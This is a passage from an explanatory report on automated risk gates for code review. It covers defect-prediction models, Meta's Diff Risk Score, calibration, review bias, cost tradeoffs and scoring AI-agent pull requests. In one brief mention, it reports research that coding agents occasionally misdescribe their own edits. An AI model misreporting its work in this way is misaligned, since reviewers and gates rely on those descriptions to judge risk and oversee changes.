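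Some of the extra volume may be the same work split into smaller pull requests. Faros, a software vendor, reports in *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* that in its own data on more than 10,000 developers, AI assistant use was associated with 21% more completed tasks but 98% more merged pull requests. That is about 1.6 times as many pull requests per task (1.98 ÷ 1.21).

A risk gate is likely to have the same effect. Once developers notice that small changes merge without a wait, they have a reason to split up their work. This can be an improvement, because small changes are easier to understand and, as Harvey points out, easier to recover from. But if the failure rate falls after a gate goes live, the cause could be safer changes, dilution or both. Comparing the number of failures per month before and after the gate helps to tell them apart, as does comparing the failure rate within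 one kind of change, such as edits to database code. If the overall rate halves while both of these stay flat, the drop comes from the extra changes.

Harvey also warns against relying on a single metric, blending very different applications into one figure, and turning a metric into a target. The last matters most here because the easiest way for a team to meet a goal of a change failure rate below 1% is to have an agent submit more comment fixes.

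### What DORA found about AI and stability

In its 2024 research, DORA estimated that for every 25% increase in AI adoption, delivery instability rose 7.2% and throughput, the speed at which changes reach production, fell 1.5%. In its 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, people with higher AI adoption reported higher throughput but still reported more instability.

Google Cloud (2025) attributes this to volume: AI speeds up coding, and the extra changes lead to instability when teams lack strong automated tests, good version control and fast feedback. This explanation is plausible and matches what happened to review queues at Meta and Salesforce, but the survey didn't test it directly.

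DORA found no sign that instability does less damage where AI adoption is high. Instability was still associated with worse product performance and more burnout. This matters for gates because some people accept instability in exchange for speed, on the grounds that a team that ships quickly can also repair things quickly, which should limit the damage.

None of this is evidence for or against letting a gate approve changes. DORA measured AI adoption by asking how much people relied on AI at work, how much they trusted its output and how often they turned to it when they had a problem. It didn't ask what share of their code an agent had written or whether anyone had reviewed it. In the same survey, 61% of respondents said they never used AI in agent mode, where it works largely unsupervised, so the finding is mostly about people coding with an assistant.

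The survey also can't establish cause. It compares people at one moment, so unstable teams may have turned to AI to help with their backlog, or pressure from management may have produced both heavy AI use and rushed releases. DORA now describes its results as comparisons instead of effects. Respondents also estimated failure rates from memory, and the estimates may be poor for anyone who doesn't handle incidents. People with higher AI adoption rated their code quality higher too, so developers can have a better opinion of their code while reporting worse failure rates.

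A survey can put the same questions to thousands of people, including many at companies that would never publish their incident records. The link between AI adoption and instability appeared in two successive years, even as the link with throughput changed sign, which makes the instability link harder to dismiss as chance. Someone deciding about a gate therefore has good reason to measure stability before and after, but can't use the survey to estimate how many failures to expect.

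*DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026) reports that DORA is running no survey and publishing no annual report this year, so there will be no 2026 figure to compare. Circei heads Waydev, which sells engineering metrics, but Coelho also discusses Google's decision to stop the annual survey. In May 2026, DORA did publish a report on the financial return from AI. *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (DevOps Paradox, 2026) summarizes its message as "AI scales up an organization's existing problems when its engineering is weak", which continues the 2025 theme.

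More recent data cover an earlier stage, when code is built and tested. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026), from the testing company CircleCI's newsletter Confident Commit, draws on more than 22 million automated build and test runs from August 2026. The success rate on main branches, which hold the shared version of the code, had recovered from a five-year low. This is encouraging, and the rate was measured rather than recalled. But the checkout change would have counted as a success in these data, because it builds properly and passes its tests.

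### Harms that appear late or never

A 30-day window suits failures that people notice quickly, but it can miss those caused by duplicated code. Suppose an agent needs to calculate sales tax and copies the existing calculation into a new file instead of calling the original. Both copies work until the tax rate changes eight months later, when a developer updates only one and half the invoices go out wrong. The company will record the developer's update as the cause, so the failure won't count against the change that created the duplicate or the gate that approved it.

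A dormant vulnerability can go unnoticed for even longer. If a new page doesn't check whether a user has permission to see a document, it still works normally for everyone who follows the ordinary links. The failure doesn't show up in any measure on the list until a scanner, a researcher or an attacker finds the gap.

A team loses understanding of its code when the code keeps changing and fewer people can explain how it works. No event in the repository marks this loss, and the harm comes during an outage, when nobody knows where to look. The engineer writing for LeadDev lists incidents that take longer to diagnose among the signs that a team's metrics overstate the health of its systems. DORA's recovery time may reflect some of this, but a quick rollback can restore service before anyone has understood the fault, so a company should record time to diagnosis separately.

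Thoughtworks' *DORA metrics* recommends rework rate as an early warning that unchecked AI-assisted development is creating technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts in code cause later. Rework rate should work for debt that soon produces bugs, but it won't detect debt that only slows every later change.

Studies of AI-written code often end too early to detect these harms. For example, He and colleagues checked for follow-up fixes for only 14 days. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) covers a longer period in public repositories. The researchers looked for each problem that an AI-written change had introduced in the latest version of the code. They used static analysis, which checks code against a set of rules without running it, and matched problems by the rule and a little of the surrounding code, because line numbers shift as a file changes. They also tracked files that developers had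 renamed, and recorded whether anyone had modified the files since.

That last step helps with interpretation. A problem that survives in a file developers edit every week has been overlooked or tolerated many times, while one that survives in an abandoned project may never bother anybody. A problem can also disappear because someone fixed it or deleted the whole feature. Static analysis finds only what its rules describe, so it is better at finding unused variables and risky function calls than a bug that charges a customer twice.

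The share of problems that survive to the latest version doesn't directly show how long they last. Rapid growth in AI-written code can inflate it, because more of the problems are recent. Suppose a company's agents introduced 100 problems a year ago, of which 30 remain, and 300 last month, of which 270 remain. The overall survival rate is 300 out of 400, or 75%, although only 30% of the older problems lasted a year. To measure how long problems last, the company should group them by the month they entered the code and compare groups at the same age. It should do the same for problems in human-written changes.

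For a gate, the same method can detect harms that don't appear in the incident log. The company takes a random sample of automatically approved changes and a matched sample of changes that people reviewed, then checks both after six and 12 months. It reruns the security scanners, searches for duplicated code and asks the team that owns each change to explain what the code does. Because scanners improve over time, it has to scan both samples with the same version on the same day.

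## Building the risk score and setting the threshold

Once a company has chosen which failure to count, it can compare past changes that caused that failure with those that didn't, and use the differences to score new changes. Researchers call this just-in-time defect prediction because the prediction is made when a developer submits the change. Older models predicted which files would contain defects, so somebody had to find the change that had introduced the defect and a developer who remembered making it.

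### From telephone switches to neural networks

Audris Mockus and David Weiss published one of the first change-level models in 2000. It estimated the risk of modifications to a large telephone switch's software from measures such as the number of files touched and lines added. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* (Kamei, Shihab and colleagues, 2013) applied the idea to more than 250,000 changes in six open-source and five commercial projects. It used 14 features in five groups, which later models have largely kept.

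| Group | What it measures | Why it might predict defects |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Lines added, lines deleted, length of the files beforehand | More code leaves more room for mistakes |
| Spread | Subsystems, directories and files touched, and how evenly the edits fall across them | The author has to keep track of more places |
| Purpose | Whether the change fixes a bug | Code that has had one bug tends to have others |
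| File history | How many developers have edited the files, how long ago, and in how many separate changes | Many hands and recent edits make code harder to follow |
| Author experience | The author's earlier changes, in total, recently and in this subsystem | Newcomers know less about what their edits could break |

Entropy measures how evenly the modified lines are spread across files. If a share *pₖ* of the modified lines falls in file *k*, the entropy is −Σ *pₖ* log₂ *pₖ*, and dividing by log₂ *n* for *n* files scales it to between 0 and 1. A change that modifies 30, 20 and 10 lines in three files scores 0.92, while one that modifies 58, 1 and 1 scores 0.15.

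A logistic regression turns the features into a probability:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each *x* is a feature and each *b* is a weight, which the computer chooses so that past defective changes get high scores and clean ones get low scores. With a cutoff of 0.5, the models found 64% of the defect-inducing changes on average, and 34% of the changes they flagged were defective. In a typical open-source project from the study, they flagged 3.4 of the 9.4 changes made each day, about 1.3 of them correctly. This is useful if a flag only means that a change gets extra attention. But if unflagged changes skipped review, about a third of all defective changes would merge unread.

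Kamei and colleagues also found that risky changes take a long time to read. They imagined reviewers with time for only 20% of all modified lines. If these reviewers started with the changes that had the highest predicted probability of a defect, they would reach 5% of the defect-inducing changes in open-source projects and 8% in commercial ones. Picking changes at random would find 20%. Ranking them by predicted defects per line raised the share found to 35% across all the projects. Low-scoring changes are mostly short, so a gate that waives review for the lower-scoring half of changes probably saves much less than half of the reading.

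Later researchers tried neural networks that take the code itself as input. In *Deep Just-in-Time Defect Prediction*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested two well-known networks, DeepJIT and CC2Vec, on 310,370 changes from six projects. They measured AUC, the chance that a random defective change scores higher than a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The networks averaged about 0.71. A logistic regression that used only the number of added lines averaged 0.72 and trained in a hundredth of a second instead of 15 minutes.

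Zeng and colleagues found that DeepJIT's published program didn't process the code as its paper described. It replaced the edits in each file with the same fixed label, so the network received little more than the number of files. When they restored the real code, the predictions got worse.

*Feature Sets in Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (2022) likewise found that a deep model did worse than simple features on every measure except recall at a 20% cutoff, where the deep model was about 10% better. Recall at a cutoff is close to what a gate needs. *Bridging Expert Knowledge with Deep Learning Techniques for Just-In-Time Defect Prediction* (2024) got better results by combining a simple model with a deep one. A company should therefore build the simple regression first and keep it as a baseline, even if it expects to use a language model.

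### Labelling past changes

A model can only learn from past changes if something marks which ones were faulty. Most researchers use an automatic method called SZZ, after its inventors Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2021), in *Problems with SZZ and features*, call it the de facto standard. It works in three steps:

1. Search the messages that developers attach to changes for words such as "fixed" or "bug", or for a bug number.
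2. Look up the number in the bug tracker to confirm that the change fixed a reported bug.
3. Take the lines that the fix altered, find the earlier change that last touched each of them, and label those earlier changes defect-inducing.

Every other change counts as clean. Suppose an engineer stops the double charges in the checkout example by adding a line that gives each payment a unique reference, so that the payment service ignores repeats. The fix alters no existing line, so SZZ has nothing to trace, and the change that caused the double charges is labelled clean in the training data. If the fix does alter an existing line, but someone has re-indented that line since the bug was introduced, SZZ may identify the re-indenting as the cause.

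Errors can enter at every step. *Labelling Bug-Fixing Commits with Local Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) notes that all three usual ways of identifying bug fixes make mistakes, which carry through to everything built on them. Variants of SZZ trade one kind of error for another. In tests reported in *LLM4SZZ* (2025), the basic version found the largest number of bug-introducing changes, while R-SZZ wrongly flagged the fewest changes. Using a language model to weigh the context improved precision by 2.4% to 9.2%.

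Even reference datasets that draw on information from developers can contain wrong labels. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (2026), which tested the coding agent Claude Code on tracing bugs to the changes that introduced them, found seven in one such dataset but could correct only four. For the other three, the public history had too little information or several changes had contributed to the bug in different ways.

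A company can avoid much of this by having engineers record the cause of each serious failure, as Meta does. In *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025) knew of only one earlier publication in which the development team itself had tagged the changes that caused outages. They add that the label "bug" can be nearly meaningless, since it covers more than 75% of all changes in some projects.

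Recent changes are also hard to label because defects can take months to find. In the six projects that Zeng and colleagues studied, the median time from the appearance of a defect to its fix ranged from 243 to 526 days, so a change merged six months ago may look clean only because nobody has found the bug. A model trained on such changes learns to treat faulty code as safe. Zeng and colleagues dropped the most recent data for this reason, but that leaves the model trained on an older version of the codebase. *KG-Commit* (2026) cites research showing that these models get worse over time as the characteristics of risky changes shift.

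Production incidents usually appear sooner than ordinary bugs, which makes them easier to learn from. A company that counts incidents within 30 days should exclude at least the latest 30 days from its training data, plus the time its engineers take to find the causes.

### How Meta built its Diff Risk Score

Meta developed its Diff Risk Score (DRS) for code freezes, periods such as the holiday shopping season when it stopped engineers from landing diffs. Before it had a model to choose which diffs to block, Meta had experts list the parts of the codebase they considered dangerous. According to Mockus and colleagues, these lists would have blocked 27.3% of diffs and caught 38% of incidents. A simple regression that learned from Meta's records and scored individual files would have caught 56% while blocking the same share, and one that scored whole diffs would have caught 60.8%.

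*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes the regression then in use. It had about a dozen features, which the team chose from nearly 100. Many resembled Kamei's, such as the number of files in the diff and the number of diffs its author had landed before. Others recorded whether a file belonged to a critical service and whether an earlier change to the same file or folder had caused an incident. The regression didn't take the code itself as input, so it might give a high score to a diff that only added comments to a file where earlier changes had caused incidents.

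Abreu and colleagues then tried language models that could read it. The best was iDiffLlama-13B, a version of Meta's Code Llama with 13 billion parameters, which Meta had trained further on its own code and past diffs. Language models produce text, so the team had to turn one into a source of scores:

1. They took past diffs and gave the model each one's title, its edits and its test plan, which lists the commands the author ran to check the work.
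2. They put markers around this input to show that a risk label came next, then added "1" if the diff had caused an incident and "0" if it hadn't.
3. They fine-tuned the model, adjusting its parameters to make the correct label more probable.
4. To score a new diff, they left the label off and read the probabilities that the model assigned to "0" and "1" as the next token, or unit of text.

If the model gives "1" a probability of 0.12 and "0" a probability of 0.86, for instance, the score could be 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.86), or about 12%. Asking the model to write out a risk score would be simpler, but Abreu and colleagues thought the scores would be unreliable because the model might not use the same scale for every diff.

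Only 1,981 of the 855,282 training diffs had caused incidents. A model could be right 99.8% of the time by always predicting no incident, so the team resampled the training data until it had five harmless diffs for every harmful one. They did not resample the test data, which consisted of 181,052 later diffs, from July to October 2023, that had caused 305 incidents.

| Riskiest share of diffs flagged | Incidents caught by the regression | Incidents caught by the best language model | Ratio |
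|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% | 1.40 |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% | 1.52 |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% | 1.05 |

The model's advantage over the regression came from fine-tuning. When the team fed the untuned model's internal representation of each diff to a separate classifier, the classifier caught fewer incidents than the regression at all three levels. A larger model that had not been trained on past diffs also did worse, which suggests that this training helped too. The advantage held in another part of Meta with 160 incidents, where the same model caught 21.9%, 39.4% and 88.8% of them at the three levels.

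The last row of the table matters most for a gate that lets half of all diffs through. Although the ratio is only 1.05, the number of incidents missed fell by a quarter, from about 47 to 35. With so few misses, the true share missed is still uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 16%.

These results are out of date because Code Llama is based on Llama 2, a model family from 2023, and current models understand code far better. Meta wrote in August 2025 that DRS was running on a fine-tuned Llama model that used both the code and its metadata, and that DRS had 19 uses inside the company. Meta gave no new accuracy figures.

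### Prime Video and an open-source score

Amazon's Prime Video, which freezes deployments during big live broadcasts, has built its own risk score, described in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026). The team trained it on 149 changes that engineers had linked to incidents and 2,831 that they hadn't. The score uses 28 features of the edit itself and nothing about the author or the file's past, so it can be used on new projects. A language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, measures most of the features, such as how deeply the code nests one condition inside another. XGBoost, a conventional method that adds up many small decision trees, then produces the score.

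The model found 78.8% of the risky changes, and 92.6% of the changes it flagged were risky. The team also gave a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a few examples and asked it to judge the risk directly. It found about as many risky changes, but only 15.7% of the changes it flagged were risky.

Prime Video's figures look much better than Meta's. Its model flagged about 4% of changes and caught 79% of the risky ones, while Meta's best model flagged 5% and caught 26%. Part of the gap may come from how Kurup and colleagues tested Prime Video's model. They split the data at random into ten parts and predicted each part from the other nine, so the model could learn from changes made after the ones it was predicting. Related changes from a single incident could also end up in both the training and test data. Meta trained on earlier diffs and tested on later ones, which matches real use because a gate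 can only learn from past changes. Kurup and colleagues say they still need to test the model on later data and run it in shadow mode. They intend it to flag changes for people to look at, and don't propose using it to waive review.

The study's findings on size also differ from earlier work. Features of code structure predicted risk well on their own, while measures such as lines added did poorly and made the full model slightly worse. In the test by Zeng and colleagues, lines added had outperformed neural networks. The results may differ because SZZ exaggerates the importance of size, since a change with more lines is more likely to contain one that a later fix happens to touch. Prime Video's labels came from incident reports, so they wouldn't have this bias.

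Companies without Meta's resources can start from the open-source scoring tool that Sayedsalehi, Rigby and Mockus published in November 2025. The tool uses a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, which took about two weeks to train on a single graphics processor. The training and test data, split in time order, come from ApacheJIT, a public collection of 106,674 changes to 14 Apache projects, 28,239 of them bug-inducing. *DRS-OSS* reports an AUC of 0.895. The 5% of changes that the tool scored as riskiest included 31.5% of the bug-inducing changes, the riskiest 10% included 50.3%, and the riskiest 30% included 86.4%. The paper also warns that Llama's original training data may have included some of the Apache code.

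The first of those recall figures, 31.5% when the tool flags the riskiest 5% of changes, can't be right if it comes from the same test as the tool's other results. The tool's published precision, recall and accuracy imply that about 19% of the test changes were faulty. At that rate, even a perfect model that flagged 5% of changes would catch only 26% of the faulty ones. Anyone adopting the tool should measure recall on their own changes in any case.

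### What a threshold lets through

To see what these percentages mean for a gate, suppose it uses Meta's best 2024 model to score 10,000 changes and sends the flagged ones to human reviewers. Suppose also that 20 of the 10,000 changes cause incidents, a base rate of 0.2%, which is close to Meta's.

| Riskiest share flagged | Changes people read | Incidents among them | Changes nobody reads | Incidents among them |
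|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 5.2 | 9,500 | 14.8 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 8.5 | 9,000 | 11.5 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 17.7 | 5,000 | 2.3 |

Flagging the riskiest 5% saves the most reading, but leaves about 15 of the 20 incidents among changes that nobody reads. Flagging the riskiest half leaves about two. Flagging a random half would leave ten, so the score picks out risky changes better than chance.

In the first row, flagged changes are five times as likely as average to cause an incident (5.2 ÷ 500 against 20 ÷ 10,000). A vendor could truthfully quote that figure, and it would help someone decide where to add scrutiny, but anyone deciding where to remove scrutiny needs the last column. They should also check whether a percentage refers to the riskiest or the safest changes, because flagging the riskiest 5% lets the other 95% through, while Meta's P5 threshold lets through only the safest 5%.

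Even at the strictest setting in the table, 99.65% of the changes that people read cause no incident. Reviewers who know this may start approving changes without checking them carefully, even though the gate selects the riskier ones for review.

### From a ranking to a probability

The table depends only on ranking, meaning whether risky changes score higher than safe ones, and not on calibration. A score is calibrated if, for example, about 1% of the changes it rates at 1% cause incidents. A model can rank perfectly and still be badly calibrated, since multiplying calibrated scores by ten makes them ten times too high but leaves the order unchanged.

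Resampling, which Meta and most other builders use, spoils calibration. A model that sees one harmful diff for every five harmless ones in training will put the average risk near 17%, when it is really about 0.2%. The correction uses odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

true odds = model's odds × (real base-rate odds ÷ training odds)

Here the last term is (0.002 ÷ 0.998) ÷ (1 ÷ 5), or about 0.01. A diff that the model rates at 50% therefore has a real risk of about 1%, and one rated at 10% has a real risk of about 0.11%.

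*On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction* (2025) describes two more general corrections that use a separate set of past changes. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw outputs by a single number, which makes the scores more or less extreme. Platt scaling fits a small logistic regression to the raw outputs and can also shift all of them up or down. A company needs that shift to correct the error from resampling. Temperature scaling can't correct it on its own because it always leaves a 50% score at 50%.

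Meta avoids the issue by setting its thresholds as percentiles. Mockus and colleagues ran the model over three to six months of diffs and set the cutoff at the score that the desired share of them exceeded. This needs only a good ranking and lets managers choose the workload directly. However, a percentile doesn't measure how dangerous the changes below it are, since half of all changes would still fall below the median if every change became twice as risky.

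A company can check calibration by grouping changes with similar scores and comparing predicted incidents with actual ones. This takes a lot of data. If 5,000 changes have a predicted risk of 0.05% each, the company should expect 2.5 incidents, and anything from none to six would be unsurprising.

### The score assumes that somebody reviewed the change

The changes in Meta's training data had gone through peer review before they landed, so a score trained on them estimates how likely a change is to fail after people have reviewed it. A gate that lets changes skip review requires an estimate of how likely they are to fail without it, which even a perfectly calibrated score would not provide.

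Medicine has a well-known example of this mistake. Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) describe a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the low-risk ones at home. One model learned that having asthma lowered a patient's risk. This was true in the hospital records because doctors sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients. If a hospital had used the prediction to send patients with asthma home, it would have taken away the care that lowered their risk.

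Code review can have the same effect. Suppose 5,000 changes all have a calibrated score of 0.05%. Of these, 4,500 affect internal tools, where reviewers never stop a fault. The other 500 affect payment code, where two experts read every line and stop 95% of the faults. Without the experts, 1% of the payment changes would fail, which is 20 times their score. Waiving review for all 5,000 would raise the expected number of incidents from 2.5 to 7.25, and every added incident would come from payment code.

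If a change would fail with probability *u* without review, and reviewers stop a fraction *r* of such failures, the score estimates *u*(1 − *r*). A low score can therefore mean that the change is harmless or that review works very well on it. The scores understate the risk without review, but they still rank changes correctly if *r* is the same for all of them. If *r* varies, the ranking can also be wrong, and the gate may waive the reviews that prevent the most failures.

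Meta's data show signs of this. Mockus and colleagues found that diffs with more reviewers, and diffs to code with better test coverage, were *more* likely to cause incidents. They attribute this to experienced engineers sensing which changes are dangerous and scrutinizing them more, which removes some but not all of the extra danger. In the hospital, the extra care more than made up for the danger. Neither set of records shows what would have happened without the extra care.

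The team didn't want developers to take the model as advice to review and test less, so they replaced these features with others that predicted incidents about as well. The replacements make the score easier to explain to engineers, but the model is still trained on incidents that happened after review.

None of this was a problem for code freezes, because Meta's engineers reviewed every diff whether or not a freeze was on, so failure after review was the right thing to predict. In the winter 2023 freeze, engineers landed 42% more diffs than a year earlier, and Meta had 52% fewer incidents. Other things may have changed between the two winters, and either way the result can't show that low-scoring diffs are safe without a reviewer.

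The bias may be small. DRS raises the score of files with past incidents and files in critical services, and these probably include much of the code that gets the closest review. A fixed rule that always sends payment code to a person would remove the danger in the example. But a company can't measure the bias by testing the score more thoroughly on reviewed changes.

### Data that would show the effect of removing review

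The clearest evidence would come from an experiment in which the company randomly picks half of the changes that score below the proposed threshold, merges them without review, and compares their failures with those of the reviewed half. Because the choice is random, the groups differ only in whether somebody reviewed them. Mockus and colleagues say such experiments are rare in this field because a serious incident may do too much damage. The company could limit the damage by starting with only the lowest-scoring changes that a revert can fully undo.

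The other obstacle is the size of the trial. If 0.05% of reviewed changes cause incidents, the company needs about 47,000 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. Few companies could manage that in a reasonable time. Bug fixes are more common than incidents, so a trial that measures them can be smaller. Detecting a rise in their rate from 4% to 5% takes about 6,700 changes per group, but that trial won't reveal much about rare disasters.

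Review records can help without an experiment. Most models learn from the merged version of a change, after the author has corrected whatever the reviewer found. A company could instead score the version first submitted, and label it faulty if it either caused a failure later or contained a fault that would have caused one had a reviewer not stopped it. The score would then estimate *u* instead of *u*(1 − *r*). Somebody has to judge which review comments prevented a real failure, and those judgements will be rough. The method also can't count faults that nobody noticed. Still, it would give the payment changes in the example a score near 1%.

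Deferred reviews are another good source of data, because the change runs in production before anyone reads it. If later reviewers find serious faults in 3 of 1,000 such changes, the company knows roughly how many it would miss by dropping the reviews, at least for changes similar to those it already merges before review.

Changes that skipped review in the past are weaker evidence. Engineers often skip it because they think a change is trivial, which makes unreviewed changes look safe, or because they are rushing to end an outage, which makes them look dangerous. Adjusting for size and file type helps only if those features reflect the engineer's reasons for skipping review.

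Once a gate is running, the company should record who, if anyone, reviewed each change and include this in the training data. Otherwise the next version of the score will be trained on a mix of reviewed and unreviewed changes with no way to tell them apart, and its estimates will be harder to interpret than before.

### Weighing review hours against incidents

With an estimate of *r*, a company can put a price on each threshold. Waiving review is worthwhile when the time it saves is worth more than the failures it adds:

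cost of one review > added chance of an incident × cost of an incident

Suppose a review costs $40 (20 minutes of an engineer's time at $120 an hour) and an average incident costs $50,000. Waiving the review then saves money on average if it raises the chance of an incident by less than 0.08 percentage points, or one extra incident per 1,250 changes.

The incidents in the earlier table all got past reviewers, so they would happen with or without the gate. If *m* of them come from low-scoring changes, the earlier formula implies that removing review from those changes adds *m* × *r* / (1 − *r*) incidents. The next table shows the net gain or loss over 10,000 changes, assuming *r* is the same for every change.

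| Riskiest share flagged | Review time saved | Net result if *r* = 0.2 | Net result if *r* = 0.5 | Net result if *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $200,000 | +$171,000 | +$85,000 | −$260,000 |
| 10% | $360,000 | +$216,000 | −$217,000 | −$1.9 million |
| 5% | $380,000 | +$196,000 | −$358,000 | −$2.6 million |

If reviewers stop one fault in five, flagging 10% of changes is the best of these choices. Flagging only 5% saves another $20,000 of review time but adds about $40,000 in incident costs. If reviewers stop half of the faults, the company should flag half of the changes. If they stop four in five, it shouldn't waive review at any of these thresholds, though a threshold that flags more changes might still save money.

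With half of the changes flagged and *r* at 0.5, switching from Meta's regression to its best language model would avoid about 0.8 added incidents, worth roughly $39,000. An error in *r* can cost far more, so a company that has a decent score but has never measured its reviewers should spend the next month measuring them.

The savings in every row are probably overestimated, because low-scoring changes tend to be short and take less than 20 minutes to read. The calculation also leaves out the benefits of review besides preventing incidents, such as spreading knowledge of the code.

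The average cost of an incident can also mislead. If 99 incidents cost $10,000 each and one costs $4 million, the average is about $50,000, but about 80% of the total cost depends on whether the gate lets that one change through. DRS predicts whether a change will cause an incident, not how bad the incident will be. A company should therefore identify the code that could cause its worst incidents, have a person review every change to that code, and use the calculation only for other changes.

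## Checking the score on AI-written changes and adding an AI reviewer

Most of the research behind these scores used code changes written by people. The features it used predict defects partly because of human factors, such as a newcomer's unfamiliarity with the code. An agent may fail for other reasons, so a score trained on people's changes could rank an agent's changes in the wrong order. Even if the order is right, the score could overstate or understate the risk of all of them.

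### What the features measure when the author is an agent

Author experience is the first feature to lose its meaning when an agent writes the code. If an agent submits everything through one bot account, then after 20,000 merged changes that account counts as the most experienced developer in the company, and it keeps that record when the vendor swaps in a different model. If the agent works through a developer's account instead, the score is based on that person's experience, even if they never read the code. Researchers can run into the same problem. To compare agents and people fairly, *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) used the same features for both, including the submitter's number of past reviews and follower count.

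The size of a change is still informative, but its significance varies by agent. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests from Python projects with the same number of human ones, and estimated how likely each agent's pull requests were to be merged.

| Agent | Lines changed, against human pull requests | Files changed | Estimated chance of merging |
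|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | More | More | 84.3% |
| Codex | Slightly fewer | No clear difference | 73.5% |
| Cursor | No clear difference | Slightly fewer | 63.9% |
| Copilot | Fewer | Fewer | 59.6% |
| Devin | More | No clear difference | 43.0% |

The size differences are all small, but a score that relies on size would still send more of Claude Code's changes to human reviewers and let more of Copilot's through, even if both tools' changes had faults at the same rate.

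The answer also depends on whether the unit is the pull request or the commit, one of the saved steps that make up a pull request. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, studied commits in 1,226 repositories. The median Copilot commit changed 26 lines, compared with 21 for people and 60 for Claude Code.

Risk scores may also be too low for code that looks simple. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that AI models wrote shorter, structurally simpler programs than people did, but with more security vulnerabilities. The study used generated samples rather than agent pull requests, so the pattern may not carry over. If it does, a risk model that relies on complexity as the sign of danger will underrate the risk of AI-written changes.

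Descriptions have changed the most. In the typical repository that Horikawa and colleagues studied, the median Claude Code commit message had 73 words and the median human one had 10. Meta's Diff Risk Score takes a diff's title and test plan as input. A careful test plan used to suggest a careful author, but an agent can write one for every change. Agents also occasionally misdescribe their own edits, according to research summarized in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026). A company can check how much this matters by scoring the same changes with and without their descriptions. If many changes cross the threshold only because of their descriptions, the score depends on text that an agent can produce with little effort.

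File history should transfer best to AI-written changes because it describes the code rather than the author. But if agents triple the number of edits, every file will start to look frequently edited. Old human changes are a poor baseline even for new human ones. Horikawa and colleagues found that between 2020 and 2026, human commit messages grew longer and human changes touched more lines per file.

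New models and tools keep shifting these patterns. Horikawa and colleagues trained classifiers to tell agent commits from human ones after removing the agents' signatures. The classifiers detect authorship, not faults, but they use features similar to those in risk scores, so they show what can happen to a fixed threshold. With a threshold tuned on four other agents, a classifier caught only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits. Without retraining, a classifier trained on data from June 2025 ranked Copilot's commits well in July (an AUC of 0.83), poorly the following May (0.61) and fairly well again in August (0.78). The likely cause of the drop was a temporary change in the message templates that Copilot's workflow used. A risk score might hold up better, but its owner would have to keep testing it to know.

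### What studies of agent pull requests have measured

Much of this research uses AIDev, a public dataset of 932,791 agent pull requests. Many studies rely on a curated subset of 33,596. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that 21,799 of these came from OpenAI's Codex and only 459 from Claude Code, so pooled results from the subset mostly reflect Codex in 2025.

The evidence on faults mildly favours agents. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that developers reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones. An agent's commit was also the last one before a person's bug fix in the same file less often than the agent's share of commits would predict. Developers may give agents safer work, though. *Will It Survive?* (2026) found that 35.6% of the commits that later modified agent code were corrections, against 32.5% for human code, which is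 close to no difference.

Bugs in AI-written code seem similar to those in human code. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) notes that they often overlap with common human mistakes, though their variety grows as models evolve. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested the overlap more directly in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*. They collected 212 real changes that had each introduced a defect, gave agents the original tasks, and ran the tests from the later fixes on the agents' code. The best of eleven models, Claude Opus 5, completed the task and avoided the defect in 24.5% of cases. The models did worse on silent defects, where the code runs but returns a wrong answer (12.5% on average), than on defects that raise an error (18.5%). The double charge in the checkout example is a silent defect. Because every defect in the set came from a real project's history, the test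 can't show whether agents also make mistakes that people don't.

Acceptance is easier to study than failure, but it's a poor substitute because maintainers can merge faulty changes and reject sound ones that nobody wanted. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.958 for predicting which pull requests merge. Always guessing "merged" scores 0.957, because nearly 92% of them did. The AUC of about 0.68 is more informative. The most influential features were the lengths of the description and title.

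Models that predict review effort are even easier to mistake for risk scores. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, predicted which agent pull requests would fall in the top fifth for reviews and comments. Their model reached an AUC of 0.96 on later pull requests and 0.83 on repositories it hadn't seen, compared with 0.65 on those repositories for size alone. These are good results for planning reviewers' time. But 28.3% of the pull requests were merged within a minute, presumably unread, and those count as low effort. A gate that used these predictions to approve changes would partly be selecting the kinds of changes people already merge with little or no review.

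A search of recent preprints found no study that trained a defect predictor on human-written changes and tested it on agent pull requests. *Will It Survive?* comes close. It tries to predict which agent-written files somebody will later modify, but about two-thirds of the later commits weren't corrections. In February, *AIDev* (2026) still listed as an open question which agent pull requests reach production and last without a revert or an urgent fix. Anyone who claims a score works equally well on AI-written changes should therefore have their own data to support it.

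### Validating the score by author and model

A company can produce that data from its own records.

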